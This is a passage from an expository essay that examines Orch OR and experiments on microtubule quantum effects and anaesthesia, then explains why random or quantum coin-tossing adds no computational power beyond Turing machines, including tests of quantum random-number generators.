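More recent experiments have looked for quantum effects directly, using tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and gives some of the energy back as fluorescence, but the energy can first pass to another tryptophan nearby. Aarat Kalra, Gregory Scholes and colleagues measured how long the fluorescence lasted in microtubules outside the body and worked out that the energy had travelled 6.6 nanometres. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, the energy persisted for about 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the result is hard to explain if it hopped at random between molecules.

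When Kalra's team then added anaesthetics, the distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. The team attributed the reduction to changes in how the surrounding material screens electric forces. Supporters of Orch OR had predicted that anaesthetics would weaken quantum effects in microtubules, so the direction of the change supports their prediction.

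But the effect was small. Even without an anaesthetic, the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin, while Orch OR needs a state shared by 20 billion of them. The anaesthetics shortened that distance by only 12 to 15 per cent, and nobody has shown that a reduction of this size affects a neuron. Penrose's collapse law also requires nuclei to be in two places at once, but the experiment only tracked a packet of energy moving among tryptophans.

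In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported superradiance in large networks of tryptophan. In superradiance, molecules that share an absorbed packet of energy can release it together, faster and more brightly than one molecule could alone. The team predicted that the regular arrangement of tryptophans in microtubules would produce this effect, and then found that microtubules fluoresced more efficiently than expected for molecules acting separately. The calculations covered tens of thousands of tryptophans at room temperature.

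This is good evidence that warmth does not prevent every collective optical effect in a protein. But each tubulin has eight tryptophans, so the network corresponds to thousands of tubulins, not billions. Superradiance also stores information poorly, because the molecules lose their energy sooner. Collective light emission therefore does not imply that microtubules can hold a superposition for the milliseconds that Orch OR originally needed. Ma and Wang add that most of the evidence comes from preparations outside the living brain.

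### Slower anaesthesia in rats

Supporters of Orch OR are interested in anaesthetics because these drugs remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's other activity in place. The drugs that dissolve best in oil are also the most potent, a pattern called the Meyer–Overton correlation. Sergi and colleagues connect this pattern to the oily pockets inside tubulin and point out that decades of work on other proteins have not produced one complete explanation.

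An early objection was that colchicine, a gout drug, disables microtubules but does not make patients unconscious. Hameroff and Penrose replied that colchicine does not reach the brain from the blood, and that animals given it directly into the brain did seem to lose consciousness. A better test would use a drug that enters the brain and binds to microtubules without destroying them.

Khan, Huang and colleagues ran such a test in Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College and reported it in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They repeatedly anaesthetised eight male rats with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the reflex to turn over when placed on its back. After several sessions, they injected each rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules, and continued the tests for up to 22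 days. The people timing the rats did not know when the drug had replaced the dummy injection.

After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight took longer. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations, a large effect for an experiment of this kind.

The main weakness is that the rats always received the drug after the undrugged sessions, so they might simply have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated from sessions two days apart that tolerance could add about 40 seconds, which they judged too little to explain the 69-second difference. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the difference became 13 to 43 seconds, and a 40-second tolerance effect could explain nearly any difference in that range. Their estimate of tolerance was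 very uncertain, though, and the true effect could have been zero.

Four other rats that never received epothilone B also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of testing. After a 41-day break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the drugged rats after their injection. But when the researchers compared only sessions two days apart, the undrugged rats seemed to get faster, although that trend could have been chance. A group given dummy injections on the same schedule as the drugged rats would have settled whether the drug caused the slowing.

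In *Conscious active inference II* (2025), Wiest writes that a study in mice "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules alter the effect of isoflurane. Ma and Wang describe that study more cautiously as a broad replication with different drugs. They also mention that earlier treatment with taxanes, another group of microtubule-stabilising drugs, has been associated with altered sensitivity to anaesthetics in surgical patients. In an older study, such patients needed more opioid painkiller than other patients and their blood pressure rose more at the first incision, but their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ. Ma and Wang call for larger studies in independent laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance.

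Even if the effect is real, it could occur without any quantum effect, because microtubules carry supplies to synapses and a drug that changes them could alter how neurons communicate. Khan and colleagues accept that their results are potentially consistent with classical theories of consciousness, but they argue that the results still favour Orch OR, which predicted a role for microtubules in advance while classical theories made no prediction either way. This gives some support to the idea that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but the prediction would also have been correct if they mattered for an ordinary chemical reason.

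Isoflurane also strengthens the action of receptors that quieten neurons and activates cells that promote sleep. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports another target, a protein that controls the release of calcium inside cells. Editing one gene so that isoflurane could no longer activate this protein made mice resistant to the drug. Changing any one of several proteins can therefore alter anaesthesia, which makes it harder to single out microtubules as the place where consciousness occurs.

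Wiest argues in *Penrose's theory of consciousness supported by new quantum evidence* that such findings have weakened the main legitimate reason for scepticism, the belief that the brain is too warm for useful quantum states. He has a point about temperature, since warmth alone does not rule out every quantum effect in a protein. The remaining problem is scale, because the tryptophan experiments involve distances of nanometres, times of about 10⁻⁸ seconds, and excitations that move hardly any mass.

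### What a quantum computer in the brain could compute

Wiest also stresses that Penrose does not deny that neurons compute. Microtubules have to organise a great many molecules before a non-computable event can be useful, and in Orch OR a quantum computation does the organising. Everything before the collapse is computable by Hameroff and Penrose's own account, since they write that the superposition evolves "deterministically and algorithmically" until it reaches the threshold.

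A Turing machine can reproduce a quantum computation by storing one weight for every joint pattern of the tubulins. At each step it replaces every weight with a sum of fixed multiples of the old weights, following the Schrödinger equation, and at the end it applies the Born rule.

For 20 billion tubulins, the number of entries in the list would have about six billion digits. No real computer could store the list, but it is finite, so the calculation is still computable. A quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem, however fast it is.

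If Hameroff and Penrose were right about every disputed claim on decoherence, twenty billion tubulins could stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds. That would be an astonishing discovery, and it would make the brain a quantum computer, but a Turing machine could still calculate how likely the person was to see the vase or the faces. A non-computable choice between them would have to come from what Hameroff and Penrose call "some non-computational new physics", and nothing in tubulin, gap junctions or actin gel supplies it.

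They suppose that, during evolution, microtubules carried out useful quantum computations long before any animal could isolate its microtubules well enough for an orchestrated collapse. They also suppose that such computing probably still goes on throughout living things, without consciousness or any non-computable influence. By their reasoning, then, finding a working quantum computer in a microtubule would not by itself be evidence of anything that a Turing machine could not simulate.

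## A computer that tosses coins: why chance does not add the missing power

If chance determines whether a person sees the vase or the faces, a brain whose behavior depends on quantum outcomes will do things that no computer could predict. The hope that the mind acts through such unpredictable events is almost as old as quantum theory. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* quotes a letter that Turing wrote in 1932, aged 19. In it he supposed that the will determines what atoms do in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect.

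Whether this unpredictability would help the brain to answer questions that computers cannot is a mathematical problem, and mathematicians solved it in 1956.

### Counting the branches

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, including Claude Shannon, gave a Turing machine an endless tape of 0s and 1s from a random device such as a tossed coin. They asked whether the machine could then do anything that an ordinary one could not.

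A coin toss answers any yes/no question correctly half the time, even the question of whether a program will halt, so a success rate of one half shows no ability to solve the problem. If a coin-tossing machine answers every question of some kind correctly with a probability above one half, however small the margin, the theorem implies that an ordinary Turing machine can answer all the same questions without error.

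The proof consists in running every possible sequence of tosses. Take a machine that tosses a fair coin three times while it works on a question. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T), each with probability 1/8. The ordinary machine runs eight copies side by side, gives each a different sequence, and adds up the probabilities as the answers arrive:

| Tosses | Answer | Step at which it arrives | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" |
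|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | yes | 12 | 1/8 | 0 |
| HTH | no | 15 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| HHT | yes | 20 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| THT | no | 22 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| HTT | yes | 31 | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| THH | yes | 40 | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| TTH | yes | 58 | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| TTT | none | never | 5/8 | 2/8 |

At step 58 the total for "yes" passes one half, and the ordinary machine prints "yes" and stops. It does not have to wait for the TTT copy, which will run forever. The right answer must be "yes", because the coin-tossing machine gives the right answer with a probability above one half, and the total for "no" can no longer exceed 3/8.

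The same procedure works for a machine that can toss the coin any number of times, because the right answer's total exceeds one half after some finite number of steps. The tree of possibilities grows quickly, with about 10³⁰ branches after 100 tosses, but computability sets no limit on time. De Leeuw and colleagues did not consider speed, and a coin may well help a real computer finish sooner.

The coin doesn't have to be fair, either. If each toss is the collapse of a spin with weights 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, a branch with three ups has probability 0.36³, or about 0.05, and a branch with three downs has probability 0.64³, or about 0.26. The ordinary machine adds up these numbers instead of eighths. It only needs to calculate the probabilities, and the Born rule lets it do that for any quantum computation with computable starting weights.

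The original theorem is about machines that print a list for ever, which brings it closer to Penrose's argument. An item counts as on the machine's list if the machine has a better than even chance of eventually printing it. An ordinary machine can produce the same list by following all the branches and printing an item once the probabilities of the branches that contain it add up to more than one half.

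Now suppose that the items on the list are all true Π1-sentences. Since an ordinary program produces the list, the four-step proof applies to it, and some true sentence G is not on the list. So if Penrose's argument shows that people are not ordinary computers, it also shows that they are not computers that toss coins.

### Why a non-computable output is not enough

The theorem can look plainly false. In a set of slides, *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, Phillips explains it clearly and then says that it seems to him "to be nonsense". He points out that a fair coin tossed for ever will almost certainly produce a non-computable sequence, so a machine that copies out its tosses prints something that no ordinary machine can print.

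Phillips is right about the sequence, but the machine will print a different one on its next run. The theorem is about sequences fixed in advance, such as the true answers to the halting problem. The chance that *n* coin tosses match the first *n* digits of a given sequence is 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

A program with a coin cannot have even a small chance of printing the complete and correct list of halting answers. Suppose it had one chance in a million. The successful toss sequences would then make up a millionth of all toss sequences. A theorem of Henri Lebesgue implies that they cannot be spread evenly, and that after some particular opening run of tosses, more than 90 per cent of the possible continuations would succeed. A programmer could write that finite opening run into the program and then count branches as before. The result would be an ordinary program that solved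 the halting problem, which is impossible.

The chance of success is therefore exactly zero, whatever the program. The logician Gerald Sacks proved the general result in 1963. For any non-computable sequence, the probability that a random sequence would enable some program to compute it is zero.

Luck can still help with a finite number of states, as the universe of the clock and the lamp shows. Tossing a coin for each of the lamp's first 1,000 states would get them all right about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. It is far better to toss the coin ten times and read the result as a guess at how many of the first 1,000 sets of shapes fail to cover the plane. There are only 1,024 possible guesses, and a computer given the correct one, say 612, can work out all 1,000 answers.

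But the guesser cannot tell that 612 is right. With a guess of 600, the computer stops after finding 600 failures and wrongly reports that the other 400 sets succeed. With a guess of 620, it waits forever for eight more failures that do not exist. Nothing in the tosses or the computation shows whether a finished list is the correct one or the one based on 600.

### Problems with many right answers

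When a problem has many acceptable solutions, chance can sometimes achieve what no computer can. Levin's *Forbidden Information* (2013) gives the example of producing strings of digits that no program less than half their length can print. No algorithm can do this for every length, because the algorithm and the length would together make a short program for the string. Coin tosses, however, almost always succeed. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits and fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ programs shorter than 500 digits, so 1,000 tosses fail less than once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts.

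Levin also describes sets of coloured tiles that can cover the plane only in non-computable patterns. For some of these sets, dice can produce a suitable pattern.

This matters for Penrose because arithmetic, too, can be extended in many ways. A *consistent completion* of Peano arithmetic adds enough axioms to decide every statement without contradiction. Gödel proved that no program can list the axioms of such a completion. But he also hoped, in a passage that Levin quotes, that people would keep finding new axioms evident until they could settle every clear yes-or-no question, and he thought that a machine could not imitate this. If coin tosses could complete arithmetic as easily as they produce disorderly strings, quantum randomness in the brain might fulfil his hope.

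Random choices can produce a consistent completion of some specially constructed theories. Levin describes one whose undecided axioms come in pairs, so that picking one axiom from each pair at random gives a consistent completion with 99 per cent probability. *ASL Annual Meeting*, a 2003 message to a mailing list for logicians, adds that the probability can be raised to 1.

Tossing coins does not work for Peano arithmetic. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a program with a random source has probability zero of computing a consistent completion. Levin's paper strengthens this result by showing how quickly the odds worsen. He considers a universal program that answers some questions with "yes" or "no" and runs forever on the rest. The task is to answer every question *n* binary digits long, agreeing with the program whenever it answers. Apart from a slowly growing correction,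 a coin-tossing program's chance of success is at most about 2⁻ⁿ, a limit that roughly halves with each extra digit.

That is about as good as guessing how many questions the program answers, which works the same way as guessing 612. Allowing any consistent set of answers therefore gives the coin almost no advantage.

Levin's proof measures how much information two strings share. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. The shared information is

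I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

which is the number of digits saved by describing x and y together. Two copies of the same disorderly 1,000-digit string share about 1,000 digits, while two unrelated strings share almost none. Levin shows that any complete set of answers to the *n*-digit questions shares about *n* digits with the opening of one particular number, which he compares to a password. A run of coin tosses shares *k* digits with a given password only about once in 2ᵏ attempts, and no computation on the tosses can increase the amount.

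### New axioms from a coin

Coins can nevertheless supply true statements that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Lipton (2011) discusses extending arithmetic in this way in *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness*. Suppose we toss a coin a million times, call the record S, and add the axiom that no program shorter than half a million digits prints S. The axiom is almost certainly true, because there are only enough short programs to print a tiny fraction of the possible records. It is also a Π1-sentence, since it states that a search for a short program that prints S will never succeed.

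Peano arithmetic cannot prove such an axiom. If it could, a program could search through all proofs until it found one about some million-digit string, and then print that string. The search program would be much shorter than half a million digits, so the proved statement would be false.

A computer with a coin can therefore keep adding true Π1-sentences of this kind, using longer and longer records, with very little risk of error. No ordinary program could print an endless list of such sentences without including false ones, so the claim that chance adds nothing is too strong.

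But the new truths are about the coin's own record. *Attempts to work around Goedel's theorem by using randomness* reports that the mathematicians Alexander Shen and Harvey Friedman showed that most true statements remain out of reach. A counting argument shows why the method does not really help with a question like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the conjecture followed from the new axiom for more than half of all million-digit records. Peano arithmetic can prove that most records cannot be produced by a short program, so it can prove that at least one of these axioms is true. It could then prove the conjecture without any tosses.

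Two computers tossing separate coins would also add different axioms. Penrose's argument relies on the fact that mathematicians come to accept the same theorems, whoever proves them, and independent coin tosses don't explain that agreement.

### Random sequences that contain the answers

In the 1980s Antonín Kučera and Péter Gács independently proved a theorem that seems to suggest chance can add the missing power. For any infinite sequence, including the complete list of halting answers, there is a random sequence from which a program can compute it. "Random" here has a precise meaning, defined by the mathematician Per Martin-Löf, which is roughly that the sequence passes every statistical test a program could carry out.

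The binary digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Ω (omega) are the best-known example of a random sequence with this power. Ω is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its digits one by one. Anyone who had the first 20 digits of Ω could find out which programs of up to 20 digits halt. They would run all programs in parallel until the probabilities of those that had halted added up to the number given by the 20 digits. Any program of up to 20 digits still running at that point would never halt. Yet the digits of Ω pass every test that a computer could apply to a series of coin tosses.

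The Kučera–Gács theorem guarantees only that such sequences exist. One of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of 1,000 tosses matches the lamp's first 1,000 states exactly, but someone tossing a fair coin has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing it. By Sacks's theorem, the random sequences that contain the halting answers have a total probability of zero.

Frank Stephan's *Martin-Löf random and PA-complete sets* (2006) shows that if a program can use a random sequence to compute a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic, then a program can also use that sequence to solve the halting problem, even though the halting problem is the harder task.

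The theorem is more useful to Penrose if he gives up chance. Suppose that a law of nature made successive collapses follow the digits of Ω. The outcomes would look like ordinary quantum randomness to physicists who tested them with computers, even though the law fixed every outcome and the record could be used to answer questions that no computer can.

### A coin with a non-computable bias

The branch-counting proof fails if the ordinary machine cannot calculate the probabilities of the branches. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability *p*, and no program can print the digits of *p*. De Leeuw and colleagues proved that this coin does add power, because a machine can work out the digits of *p* from repeated tosses. A machine with the coin can therefore list everything that an ordinary machine could list if it were given those digits.

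One of their example machines finds the proportion of heads in the first 100 tosses, writes it in binary and keeps the first digit after the point. It takes the second digit from the proportion in the first 10,000 tosses, the third from the first million, and so on. If 56 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the proportion is 0.56, which begins 0.1000111 in binary, so the first digit is 1.

That is a very cautious schedule. After N tosses, the observed proportion typically differs from *p* by no more than about 1/(2√N). To find *k* binary digits, the error has to be about 2⁻ᵏ or less, which takes roughly 4ᵏ tosses, and even then the last digit may be wrong. If each toss is a conscious moment in Orch OR, a brain makes 40 a second:

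| Binary digits of *p* | Tosses needed | Time at 40 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,000 | 26 seconds |
| 10 | about 1 million | 7 hours |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 870 years |

Pooling results from many brains would help only with the earlier digits. Eight billion people could find 20 digits in under four seconds, but 40 digits would take them about 120,000 years. The bias would also have to stay steady to within about one part in a million for the twentieth digit to be meaningful, even though the brain would prepare its microtubules afresh for every toss.

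It is easy, in one sense, for a bias to be non-computable, since almost every number between 0 and 1 is. But the digits of a typical number are like a permanent record of coin tosses. They improve on tossing a fair coin because every reader would find the same digits, but those digits would not be answers to any question.

To be useful, the bias would have to encode mathematics. Its *n*th digit might be 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. Then 870 years of tossing would show whether each of about 20 programs halts. A bias equal to Ω would store the answers more compactly, so 20 digits might cover up to a million programs. But extracting the answers requires waiting for the last of the halting programs to stop, and as the number of digits grows, this wait eventually exceeds any limit a computer could calculate.

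Nothing in known physics suggests that any quantum probability has such a value. The mathematician Martin Davis has objected more generally that proposals of this kind get non-computable outputs only by assuming non-computable inputs. A brain that shifted the Born probabilities to carry the answers might also be able to send signals faster than light through entangled particles.

### Penrose on chance

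In his 1990 reply to commentators, Penrose rejected chance as the missing ingredient. He wrote that random choice strictly goes beyond what "algorithmic" means, "but not usefully so". Programmers who want random choices use a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary program whose output looks disorderly, and it works very well. He made the same point about machines that learn by partly random trial and error. The 1956 theorem is a stronger reason for rejecting chance than the one he gave, because it does not depend on how well a program can imitate a coin toss.

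Some commentators brought up quantum physics. Penrose told two of them that quantum mechanics is a theory "of the utmost precision" and more than a fuzziness in the classical picture.

In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose (1996) says, "When I say 'noncomputational' I don't mean random." He claims that what really happens in a collapse is "essentially different" from chance.

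Aaronson disagrees with Penrose about nearly everything else here, but credits him as one of the few sceptics about AI who understand that known physics cannot make the brain more powerful than a computer, and that a new ingredient would be necessary. Aaronson also regards the chance decay of a radioactive atom as fully compatible with the atom's being "mechanistic". In his own speculation about free will, he looks instead for events to which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. The branch-counting proof does not cover such events, since there would be no probabilities to add up, but an outcome without a probability is no more likely to be the right answer to a mathematical question.

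The theorem therefore implies that if collapses in Orch OR follow the Born rule by pure chance, the brain can reliably answer only questions that a computer can answer, however long the microtubules hold their superpositions. This version of Orch OR has the advantage of needing no unknown rule for the outcomes, but Penrose's Gödel argument rules it out as firmly as it rules out an ordinary computer.

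The theorem does not apply to a law that ties the outcomes to mathematical truth, and such a law could still leave much to chance. Suppose each collapse gave the right answer to a halting question with a probability of only 51 per cent, independently of the others. After about 13,500 collapses, which would take less than six minutes at 40 a second, the majority answer would be right 99 per cent of the time. The extra power would come entirely from the small bias towards the right answer, and the theorem implies that no computer could calculate, for every question, whether that bias favoured yes or no.

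A bias of this kind would conflict with the Born rule if the rule gave even odds for each collapse. If the brain were asked the same question thousands of times, one answer would come up too often. A law that followed the digits of Ω would avoid the conflict, but the brain would need those digits in order, starting from the first.

Levin's Independence Postulate would exclude even these laws. Under the postulate, if a mathematical sequence can be defined in *n* digits and a physical record can be located with *k* digits of directions, the two share no more than about *n* + *k* digits of information. The endless list of halting answers has a short definition, so a brain could hold much information about it only if the directions for finding that brain were very long.

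Levin supports the postulate by noting that scientists explain complicated processes in terms of simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and that he has proved that neither kind can create information about a fixed mathematical target. Any natural process that did create such information would have to be elementary, with no further explanation. Levin accepts that nobody can rule out such a process, and compares his postulate to the principle that no engine can draw power from uniform heat. Penrose's collapse would be an elementary process of this kind. Levin doubts that it exists because no known physical process creates such information, while Penrose believes in it because of the argument from Gödel's theorem.

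## A quantum random-number generator: a non-computable output that answers nothing

Levin doubts that any natural process creates information about mathematical truths. Creating a non-computable sequence is much easier, and companies sell devices that seem to do it. In ID Quantique's Quantis generator, a light-emitting diode sends photons towards a half-silvered mirror. Each photon enters an equal superposition of passing through and bouncing off, and one of two detectors then registers it as a 0 or a 1.

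Real mirrors and detectors are slightly unbalanced, so Quantis reads the raw bits in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and turns 01 into 0 and 10 into 1. If 60 per cent of the raw bits were 1s, 01 and 10 would each have a probability of 0.24, so the remaining bits would be fair as long as the photons did not influence one another.

### From probability one to certainty

An ideal generator, like a fair coin tossed forever, would produce a non-computable sequence with probability one. The possible programs can be numbered, and each prints at most one infinite sequence. The generator has zero chance of matching any particular one of these sequences, and those chances still add up to zero over the whole list. But Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018) point out in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* that this is not certainty, since an ideal coin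 could in principle land heads forever, which is a computable sequence.

Cristian Calude, Karl Svozil, Alastair Abbott and others have derived a stronger conclusion from a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. The theorem concerns whether a measurement reveals a value the system already had. It applies to systems with at least three distinguishable states, such as a particle whose spin along any axis can be +1, 0 or −1.

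Each possible state of a system can be represented as a direction in space, with the question "Is the system in this state?" attached to it. For three directions at right angles to one another, a physicist can ask all three questions in one measurement, and exactly one answer will be "yes". Each direction belongs to many such sets of three. If every question has an answer before anyone asks it, and that answer does not depend on which other two questions go with it, then a single list of answers must give exactly one "yes" in every set. Kochen and Specker found a finite collection of directions for which no such list is possible.

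Their theorem shows that some answers must be missing, but not which ones. *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2012) shows how to identify them. Suppose the system is prepared in the state (1, 0, 0), so that the answer for that direction is "yes", and that the answer for (3, 2, 1) is also already "yes". Every direction at right angles to a "yes" must be a "no". So (0, 1, −1), which is at right angles to the first, and (1, −1, −1), which is at right angles to the second, are both "no". Those two form a set of three with (2, 1, 1), which must therefore be a "yes". Continuing like this through 24 sets leads to one in which all three answers are "no", which is impossible. A similar argument excludes a "no" for (3, 2, 1), so that question has no answer until somebody measures it.

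Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica (2026), in *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing*, give a later version that covers every direction except the prepared one and those at right angles to it. To get from missing answers to non-computable bits, the argument needs five assumptions:

- The answers agree with quantum mechanics, so each set of three contains exactly one "yes".
- A measurement has a single, real result. The many-worlds interpretation denies this.
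- If an answer exists in advance, it does not depend on what else the physicist measures at the same time.
- A system prepared in a certain state has a definite "yes" for that state.
- If some program gives every result in advance, the results were already definite. This adapts a principle from a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen.

Suppose an experimenter prepares a quantum system, measures a property that has no definite value in advance, and repeats this forever. If a program could print the results, the last assumption would imply that the values were definite before measurement, which contradicts the theorem. The same reasoning applies to any infinite part of the sequence, so a program that never makes a mistake can give only finitely many of the bits.

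The proof depends mainly on two of its assumptions. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that physicists in the tradition of John Bell would reject one of them, preferring to keep definite values and let them depend on what else is measured. The other, the last assumption, excludes the fluke in which a coin's tosses happen to match a program's output, and so turns "probability one" into "certainty". The proof does not cover the photon at the mirror, which has only two outcomes, so the group designed generators with three-state systems instead.

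Even with all five assumptions, the result does not show that the bits come from chance, because every program also fails in this way on the digits of Ω, which do not come from chance.

### From quantum bits to brains

*Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) calls quantum processes of this kind physical "oracles" because their outputs are non-computable. But a Turing machine's oracle also has to give correct answers.

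Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, bases an argument about brains on such outputs. The paper describes an "Abhi machine", which repeatedly measures a two-state quantum system at times listed on an input tape and writes down the results. After N measurements there are up to 2<sup>N</sup> possible records. If the machine ran forever, it could produce any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, whereas Turing machines can print only countably many of them. Muraleedharan concludes that the machine can compute sequences that no Turing machine can.

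A second theorem applies this to action. An agent stands at one end of a line one metre long and repeatedly decides whether to move or stand still. The first decision can take it half a metre, the next a quarter, and so on, and each period lasts half as long as the one before. After infinitely many decisions, the binary digits of its position record what it decided. An agent controlled by a program can reach only computable points, while one controlled by quantum collapses could end up anywhere on the line.

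Muraleedharan argues that people need this ability because there are more possible environments than programs, and infers that no digital computer can reach human-level intelligence. But that count of environments includes infinite collections of objects. Any room a person could enter contains finitely many objects, and finite collections can be put in a numbered list, just as programs can. A robot also doesn't need a separate program for each room, because one program with a camera can act differently in each.

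Popular accounts sometimes attribute a similar inference to Penrose. According to PBS Space Time's *Was Penrose Right?*, he argues that collapse is random, that no algorithm can determine a random outcome, and that collapse may therefore escape Gödel's theorem. Penrose in fact denies that chance is what makes thought non-computational. The programme later questions how adding a random process would free anyone from Gödel's limits.

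### Some sequence, or a particular one

Muraleedharan's argument fails for the same reason that Phillips's objection to the 1956 theorem does. Computing a sequence means producing that particular sequence on request, but the Abhi machine prints a different one on each run.

Suppose the agent on the line has to reach the point one third of the way along, 0.010101… in binary. A Turing machine with two instructions can print those digits and so take the agent there. An agent that follows fair quantum coin tosses has zero probability of reaching that point, or the point whose digits record which programs halt. It will almost certainly end up at some non-computable point, but nobody can choose which. Muraleedharan adds that ordinary computation in the brain might control the odds of each collapse, but the 1956 theorem also covers that case.

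The quantum record and the halting record are both non-computable, but they have little else in common:

| | Bits from a quantum generator | Record of which programs halt |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program print the whole sequence? | No | No |
| Would a second run give the same sequence? | No | Yes |
| What does the 17th bit show? | The result of the 17th measurement | Whether program 17 halts |
| Can a program give infinitely many of the bits without error? | No | Yes |

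The last row follows from the result Abbott and colleagues proved in 2012. A program can correctly fill in infinitely many places in the halting record, for example by marking every program without loops as halting. Under the five assumptions, no program can do this for the quantum bits, so the quantum sequence is both non-computable and different from the halting record.

*Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies Levin's postulate to the sequence that records which statements of arithmetic are true. It concludes that even an entire mathematical library would share almost no information with that sequence, and the same would hold for a generator in a known laboratory. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) concludes from the same postulate that nobody could physically obtain a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic.

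### Simulating a brain that tosses coins

Suppose a collapse in a woman's brain determines whether she sees the vase or the faces, with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. No computer can predict which she will see, but a computer with its own quantum generator can calculate the two probabilities and use them to pick an outcome at random. It can do the same at each later collapse, given what has already happened. If the rest of her brain is computable, the simulation is as likely as she is to say or do any particular thing, so no series of observations could reveal which was the original.

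The simulation will not repeat her actual choices, but she would not repeat them either if someone could return her brain to its starting state and let it run again. The inability to reproduce a particular run of chance events is therefore not unique to computers.

A computer without a quantum generator can use pseudo-random bits. One standard method is to encrypt a starting block of digits with a secret key, encrypt the result, and so on, joining the results into one long string. The string is computable, and someone with unlimited time could identify it as pseudo-random by trying every key. A 256-bit key would take up to about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

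Designers try to make such strings indistinguishable from coin tosses for anyone with limited computing power, as Abbott and colleagues explain. Nobody has proved that any generator passes every feasible test, and poor ones have caused serious security failures. But a brain making 40 two-way choices a second would need only about 100 billion bits in a life of 80 years. If a good generator supplied them, no feasible test of the person's behaviour would show that the bits were not quantum. If a brain that relied on quantum chance lived for ever, it might produce an infinite sequence that no computer could, but this would give it no detectable advantage.

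### Searching billions of bits

No finite record can show that a sequence is non-computable, and changing the beginning of an infinite sequence never affects whether it is computable. Calude and colleagues note that even their ideal quantum generator could produce a billion zeros, as long as it did not produce zeros for ever. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) says that defining randomness as incompressibility is unsuitable for the finite strings used in practice.

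Standard randomness tests mostly check how often patterns occur, so they cannot detect a program that prints the binary digits of π, as Abbott and colleagues noted in 2018. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs of non-computability.

In 2010 Calude and colleagues compared ten strings of 4.3 billion bits from Quantis and ten from a photon generator in Vienna with ten from each of two mathematics programs and ten from π. The clearest difference was in how evenly short patterns occurred. On the team's measure of unevenness, the quantum sources averaged about 207,000 and 337,000, while the computed ones averaged between 40,000 and 60,000. The team presented this as evidence of non-computability, but slightly biased hardware would produce the same result, and a program can also output biased bits.

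A more direct test uses the bits to detect composite (non-prime) numbers. To check a number *n*, the Solovay–Strassen method picks a smaller number and does a quick calculation with it. If *n* is composite, at least half of the possible picks will show that it is. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that a large enough batch of picks never fails if it comes from a sufficiently incompressible string. Long pseudo-random strings are highly compressible, so they might do worse. The 2010 study included a test of this kind and found no significant difference.

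In 2018 Abbott and colleagues ran four versions of the test on 80 strings of 67 million bits from a three-state superconducting device, and on 80 more from each of five computed sources. Two versions showed no difference between the quantum and computed strings. In another, the quantum bits seemed to identify composite numbers more efficiently. But when the team swapped every 0 with a 1, which cannot affect computability, the quantum bits did worse by about the same amount, so the advantage had come from a bias in the device. The fourth version gave an ambiguous result.

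Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, increased the statistical power almost a thousandfold. They used 100 strings of 1.7 billion bits from each source, including a generator based on quantum fluctuations of the vacuum and two based on ciphers. Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023), in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, wrote that the quantum bits in that study again had no clear advantage, then reported a positive result of their own.

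They took ten strings of 4.3 billion bits from an improved three-state device and counted how often a whole batch of picks failed to show that a small composite number was composite. For the number 9, the quantum strings averaged 536 failures, against 260 and 266 for two pseudo-random sources. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.0047, just below the team's threshold of 0.005. They regard the higher count as an advantage because finding many failures requires a large variety of picks.

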